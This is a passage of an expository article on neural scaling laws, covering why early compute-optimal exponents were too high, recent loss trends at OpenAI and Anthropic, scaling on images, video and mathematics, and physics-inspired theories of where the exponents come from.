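$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

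N should therefore grow as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and D as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so the two grow in equal proportion when $\alpha = \beta$. Rosenfeld and colleagues presented this rule as one example of how their formula could be used and drew no conclusion about large language models.

The same calculation, applied to the bracket formula for N and D in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, gives $C^{0.57}$, which is much closer to Chinchilla's rule than to $C^{0.73}$. Only the exponents inside the bracket matter, because raising the whole sum to a power doesn't move its minimum. The 0.73 exponent therefore came more from the training-curve formula and the runs behind it than from the measured effects of model size and data.

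*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, later corrected the third estimate. They reconstructed the data from the DeepMind paper's graphs and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their own fit gave α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which implies an exponent of 0.51 for N, in line with the other two methods.

### Why the first exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the change to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update, and researchers usually lower it gradually over a run, which reduces the loss near the end. Kaplan and colleagues planned most of their runs for 250,000 steps and used losses from partway through, before the learning rate had come down, as the results of shorter runs. This made short training look worse than it was. Two studies in 2024 gave other explanations.

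Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to leaving the embedding tables out of both N and C. The tables grow in proportion to the vector length d. If depth and width grow together, the other parameters grow as d³, so the tables grow as the cube root of the rest. In a very small model, the tables make up nearly the whole network, so its total size grows as $N^{1/3}$, where N excludes the tables. This effectively divides the exponent α in the model term by three. With α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, the best N grows as $C^{0.51}$ for large models but as $C^{0.76}$ for very small ones.

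The 2020 models fell between these extremes. Pearce and Song simulated the 2020 study by applying the Chinchilla loss formula to its range of model sizes and leaving out embedding parameters, as it had, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained models with fewer than 5 million parameters and found an exponent of about 0.5 when they counted all parameters and about 0.75 when they left out embeddings.

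In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues started from the other end. They reproduced the original setup on two collections of web text, with models of about 5 million to 900 million parameters, and then changed one thing at a time. Their starting point was an exponent of 0.88, which is what the 2020 runs give before the correction for batch size. Three changes brought it down to about 0.5:

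- **Last layer.** They counted its cost. Leaving it out makes small models look cheaper than they are.
- **Warmup.** This is the opening phase of a run, in which the learning rate rises from zero. The original 3,000 steps of warmup take up 1.6 billion tokens, but a model with 10 million parameters should stop after roughly 200 million. Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup for smaller models.
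- **Optimizer settings.** They tuned the batch size, the learning rate and a setting of the Adam optimizer for each model size. A batch of half a million tokens is far too large for a small model.

All three problems make the best model size look too small, more so at small budgets than at large ones, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference to the exponent, though lowering the rate did improve the loss.

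The two studies agree that counting at small scale was a problem but disagree about how much else was, partly because they tried to explain different gaps. Pearce and Song asked whether counting alone could turn an exponent of 0.50 into 0.73, and found that it could. Porian and colleagues had a larger gap to explain, from 0.88 to 0.50. The 0.73 already included a correction for inefficient batches, which presumably accounted for some of the waste that Porian and colleagues removed by tuning. Still, Pearce and Song's simulation was based on well-tuned runs, so it can't show that the 2020 runs were well tuned. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that short runs might benefit from higher learning rates, which they had not tried.

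It is still unclear whether either explanation accounts for the results on other kinds of data. The pixel models of Henighan and colleagues have only 256 possible color values per token, so their last layer is small in all but the tiniest models, but their exponents are also 0.64 to 0.75. Poorly tuned short runs could be responsible, since the same group used similar methods throughout, or the best division may really be different for images.

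Some evidence suggests that the best division depends on the data, even when all of it is text. *DeepSeek LLM* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) repeated the analysis on three text collections and found exponents for model size of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58. DeepSeek-AI judged that better text justified putting more of the compute into the model. Growing model size and data at the same rate is therefore a good approximation for ordinary web text, but it may not be best for other text.

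### Loss in 2026

All of these laws describe what happens when someone scales up one training recipe, with the same kind of data, architecture and optimizer. AI companies keep changing the recipe. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use this measure in shared safety standards. (Log-perplexity, the quantity OpenAI plotted, is another name for cross-entropy loss.)

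The 13 models predict unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to their losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because under a power law each further doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

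Such a change would be very hard to get from compute alone. Suppose a company's training compute had been growing fourfold a year. On a power law with a fixed exponent, making the loss fall seven times as fast would require compute to grow by a factor of 4^7, or about 16,000, in a year.

The break in the trend partly reflects the slow progress before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, the seven-fold figure compares an unusually slow period with a period of catching up, which makes it less useful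 for predicting the pace to come.

There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so losses from before and after the change may not be fully comparable. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact in the shape of the curve, and notes that the set of unseen code is small, but doubts that this explains the result.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic responded with its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 study and now the company's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026) shows that loss has fallen over time at both companies. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors. The report also cites Sam McCandlish, who led the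 2020 study with Kaplan, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations (about 1.2 million PF-days) to train, often far less, and that people tend to overestimate the figure.

These numbers suggest that better recipes account for much of the improvement, but they do not show how much. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a version of OpenAI's plot with training compute instead of date on the horizontal axis. On that plot, models that only used more compute would follow the old curve, while models with a better recipe would fall below it.

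## Images, video and mathematics, and how physics shaped the analysis

After their 2020 study of text, Kaplan and colleagues did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language and which were universal. To find out, Henighan and colleagues later that year trained the same kind of network, a transformer that predicts the next token, on images, video, pictures with captions, and mathematics problems.

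### One kind of network, many kinds of data

A transformer can treat an image as a long sequence of numbers. Henighan et al. (2020) shrank about 100 million web photographs to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels and gave each pixel three tokens, for red, green and blue, so an 8×8 image has 192 tokens and a 32×32 image has 3,072. For video, a separate network first compressed each frame into 256 codes, and the transformer learned to predict clips of 16 frames. A program generated the mathematics problems, which covered algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other areas, and only the answers counted toward the loss.

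In nearly every case, the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here x is compute, model size or, in a few experiments, dataset size. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, and $x_0$ is the value of x at which the reducible loss would be 1 nat. For language, Henighan and colleagues used the results from GPT-3.

| Data | Exponent for compute | Exponent for model size | Floor in the compute fit (nats per token) |
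|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | 0.070 | none found |
| Images, 8×8 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 3.13 |
| Images, 16×16 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32×32 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 2.21 |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The loss curve has the same shape as in language but a different exponent, which changes even with the resolution of the same photographs. Halving the reducible loss takes about 38 times as much compute for 8×8 images and about 1,000 times as much for 32×32 images.

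The language exponent is not quite comparable with the others because its fit has no term for irreducible loss. If half of the current loss on text were irreducible, the other half would be falling with an exponent of about 0.096, close to the value for 32×32 images.

An average over many images could hide curves of very different shapes, so the researchers tracked the loss on a thousand individual 32×32 images as the models grew. In essentially all cases, this loss also followed a power law plus a constant.

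Other findings from language did not carry over. The best transformers for images and mathematics were much deeper and narrower than those for language, with a width about 5 times the number of layers rather than roughly 100 times. In text, later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones, and the improvement follows a power law. In images, the loss is highest for the first pixels and near the center, where the subject of a photograph usually is.

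### Entropy and divergence

The two terms of the formula have an interpretation in information theory. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A model that knows this has an average loss of 0.33 nats per toss, and no model can do better, because the tosses are random. This minimum is the entropy of the coin. A model that gives heads a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats. The extra 0.37 nats are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. In general,

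$$\text{loss} = \text{entropy of the data} + \text{divergence of the model from the data}.$$

Henighan and colleagues therefore take $L_\infty$ as an estimate of the entropy of the data and the reducible loss as an estimate of the divergence. This assumes that a transformer with unlimited data, size and compute would match the true distribution exactly. If transformers had some flaw that scale could not remove, the loss it caused would be included in $L_\infty$, and the entropy estimate would be too high.

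The mathematics problems show that a fitted floor can be something other than entropy. Each question determines its answer, so the entropy is zero, but the fits have floors of 0.14 nats for compute and 0.28 nats for model size. These fits are for test problems harder than those in training, which may account for part of the floor.

For images the interpretation is more natural. With C in PF-days, the fits for the loss on a whole image are

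$$L_{8\times8} = 602 + \left(\frac{1.9\times10^{3}}{C}\right)^{0.19} \qquad L_{32\times32} = 6{,}806 + \left(\frac{2.7\times10^{26}}{C}\right)^{0.10}.$$

At 1 PF-day, the reducible loss is about 4 nats for an 8×8 image and about 440 nats for a 32×32 image. With 100 times as much compute, these fall to 1.8 and 280 nats. Cutting the reducible loss to 1 nat would take 1,900 PF-days for 8×8 images, about half the compute of GPT-3. For 32×32 images it would take 2.7 × 10^26 PF-days, which is infeasible.

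Henighan and colleagues conclude that their billion-parameter models are nearly perfect models of 8×8 images. That seems right in relative terms, since the reducible loss of 4 nats is less than 1% of the total loss. The exact distance from perfection is less certain, because a separate fit to dataset size gave an irreducible loss of 599 nats instead of 602, and this 3-nat difference is almost as large as the reducible loss.

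For language, even the largest GPT-3 models gave no meaningful estimate of the floor.

### What a model gains near the floor

Scaling up a model can remain useful after its loss has flattened near its floor. Henighan et al. (2020) tested this by turning their 32×32 image models into classifiers. They replaced the last layer, which predicts pixels, with one that predicts ImageNet's object classes, then trained the whole network on labeled pictures. The classification loss and the error rate both kept falling as power laws in model size, well past the roughly 10^7 parameters at which the pixel-prediction loss had come close to its floor. Networks trained only on the labeled pictures overfitted instead.

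One explanation is that most of the loss on an image comes from fine detail that no model can predict, and only a small part comes from recognizing the object. A small drop in loss could then mean a large gain in understanding. Henighan and colleagues also suggest a less exciting explanation, that learning to predict pixels first keeps large classifiers from overfitting.

In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than any in training, but only because they had a lower loss on the training problems. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

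The researchers also used their captioned pictures to ask whether a picture is worth a thousand words. Seeing the image lowered the best models' loss on its caption by about 8 nats. The captions averaged 3.4 nats per word, so a 32×32 picture was worth two or three words.

### A physicist's questions

Jared Kaplan, who led both OpenAI studies with Sam McCandlish, was a theoretical physicist who had worked on particle physics, cosmology and string theory. In his talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* at Y Combinator's AI Startup School, Kaplan (2025) said the research started from the "dumbest possible question". People said that big data was important, so he wanted to know how big it should be and how much it helped. When AI researchers told him that learning converges exponentially, he asked whether it might follow a power law instead. The difference matters for planning because each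 additional day of training removes the same share of the remaining error on an exponential curve, while on a power law the total training time must double to do so.

The 2020 paper reflects this outlook. Just as a physicist can describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature without following individual molecules, Kaplan and colleagues described a language model by its parameters, data and compute, and treated the number and width of its layers as details. They chose a formula relating loss to model size and data partly by requiring it to behave sensibly when either became infinite. They also called the patterns of overfitting and training universal, because the same equations described models of very different sizes.

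"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compares its laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas regardless of what its molecules are made of. Kaplan et al. hoped that someone would find a "statistical mechanics" beneath the "thermodynamics" they had observed. Thermodynamics only relates bulk quantities such as heat and pressure to one another. A statistical mechanics of neural networks would derive the exponents from the data and the training process.

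Kaplan has kept using the comparison with physics. In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, slides for the Strings 2024 conference, Kaplan (2024) described training the same model on different kinds of data as "Grand Unification", physicists' name for theories that merge the fundamental forces. Kaplan also argued that physicists new to AI had an advantage over established researchers, whose habits came from engineering or from proving theorems.

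It is hard to say how much the result depended on physics. Hestness's and Rosenfeld's groups had published similar laws before 2020. In his Y Combinator talk, Kaplan said that looking for the largest trends and making them precise was more useful than any specific technique, such as quantum field theory. Approximations for very large matrices, which physicists already knew, also helped.

### How far the analogy goes

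The ideal gas law has one constant that is the same for every gas, whereas the constants in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws depend on the tokenizer and the dataset. The gas law can also be derived from theory, which explains when it fails, for example at high pressure, where molecules are so crowded that their size and mutual attraction matter. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, which made it difficult to know when to trust those laws.

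Universality in physics is also stricter than anything they found. Near a critical temperature, quantities such as the magnetization of a magnet follow power laws, and some magnets and fluids have exactly the same exponents although their atoms have little in common. Physicists explain this with renormalization, which involves repeatedly averaging over the smallest details and tracking how the description of the system changes at larger scales. Most differences between materials disappear in the process, so the exponents depend only on the few properties that remain, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetries.

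Neural networks have no such shared exponents across datasets. Those for compute range from 0.048 to 0.19. Only one exponent looked nearly universal, and its consistency surprised Henighan and colleagues. The best model size grew with compute to the power of 0.7, though later studies found a lower exponent for web text.

A weaker version of universality is more plausible. The exponent may depend on some property of the data rather than on the architecture, much as a magnet's critical exponents depend on its dimension and symmetry rather than on its microscopic details. This would fit the finding that LSTMs and transformers improve at similar rates over much of the measured range. But it would explain the exponent only if someone could identify the property and measure it separately from the loss.

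### Exponents from the dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the property is the data's dimension. Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Realistic images form a much thinner set that varies in only a limited number of independent directions, such as the lighting or an object's orientation. A smooth set of this kind is called a manifold, and the number of directions, d, is its intrinsic dimension.

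Suppose a network divides this manifold into small cells of width s and makes a separate, simple approximation in each. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Filling a d-dimensional space takes about $s^{-d}$ cells. If the number of cells grows with the number of parameters N, then s shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$.
2. Many networks are made of straight pieces. A straight piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to $s^2$.
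3. Squared error is then proportional to $s^4$, and so is the reducible part of the cross-entropy. Substituting for s gives

$$L - L_\infty \propto N^{-4/d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{4}{d}.$$

With d = 8, for example, halving the cell width takes 256 times as many parameters and cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16. The exponent can be larger than 4/d if the data have structure that makes them easier to learn, so the theory gives a lower bound on it.

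To test the prediction that α = 4/d, Sharma and Kaplan generated artificial data with "teacher" networks that had random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate the teachers and measured α from the students' losses. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighboring points in the students' last hidden layer. The measurements agreed closely with the prediction. In another test, they added together the outputs of a teacher with 3 inputs and one with 6. The theory predicts that only the larger dimension matters, because the students can learn the two parts separately, and the results matched.

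Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also matched the prediction, but the power laws were less clear on three other image datasets. For language, the hardest test, an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension in a small GPT-2 model was at least 90. That is consistent with the lower bound but far from equality. The measurement is also doubtful, because the method is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions. Within a single passage of text, the measured dimension was about 7, which suggests that no single dimension describes text well.

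The theory suggests why the power law for language holds over such a wide range. If d is 53, making a model a million times larger narrows the cells by a factor of only 1.3, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a change that small. A straight line over six orders of magnitude is therefore weaker evidence for an exact power law than it appears.

### Exponents that are always 1

Kaplan and Sharma then worked with three researchers at Google on a broader theory. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways the loss can depend on data or model size.

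In variance-limited scaling, the model size is fixed and the dataset grows very large. The loss then approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, for the same reason that Kaplan and colleagues gave for the 1/D term in their formula. A similar argument applies when the dataset is fixed and the network grows wider, with width in place of D. These exponents don't depend on the data or the architecture, which is the closest that neural scaling laws come to universality in the physicist's sense. The researchers measured values close to 1 for several combinations of dataset, network and loss function.

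In resolution-limited scaling, either data or parameters are effectively unlimited, and increasing the other lets the model distinguish finer detail. The exponents are usually below 1 and depend on the data. This case is closer to how companies train models, so the universal exponent describes the less important part of the improvement.

For linear models, which very wide networks can resemble, Bahri and colleagues derived the exponent from a list of the patterns in the data, ordered by strength. If the strength of the i-th pattern falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D patterns, the remaining error is the sum of all the weaker ones:

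$$\sum_{i>D} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{D^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The same reasoning applies to the number of parameters, so the exponents for data and parameters should be equal. For language, Kaplan and colleagues found similar but unequal values, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters.

Bahri and colleagues also altered the data to see whether the exponent changed. It stayed the same when they merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories, but adding noise to images affected it strongly. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the images than on the labels. Its relation to the measured dimension was less clear for standard image datasets than for artificial data.

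*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) treats the two kinds of scaling as parts of the same regime. The exponent for the bottleneck, whether that is data or model size, depends on the data and the model, and the exponent for the other is 1.

### Many ways to get a power law

None of this establishes why language models follow a power law. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that power laws can come from many sources, including older statistical methods such as random forests. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, lists at least three explanations for resolution-limited scaling alone. Hutter's toy model produces power laws from how often features occur, without any geometry.

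Each theory has a number that can be adjusted to match the observed exponent, such as the dimension of the data, the rate at which its patterns weaken, or the frequency of rare features. We therefore can't tell the theories apart by how well they fit the loss curve. A better test is to measure that number independently and use it to predict the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan did this successfully for artificial data but not for language. According to *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), a study of how networks change during training, it remains unclear how such theories apply to large language models.
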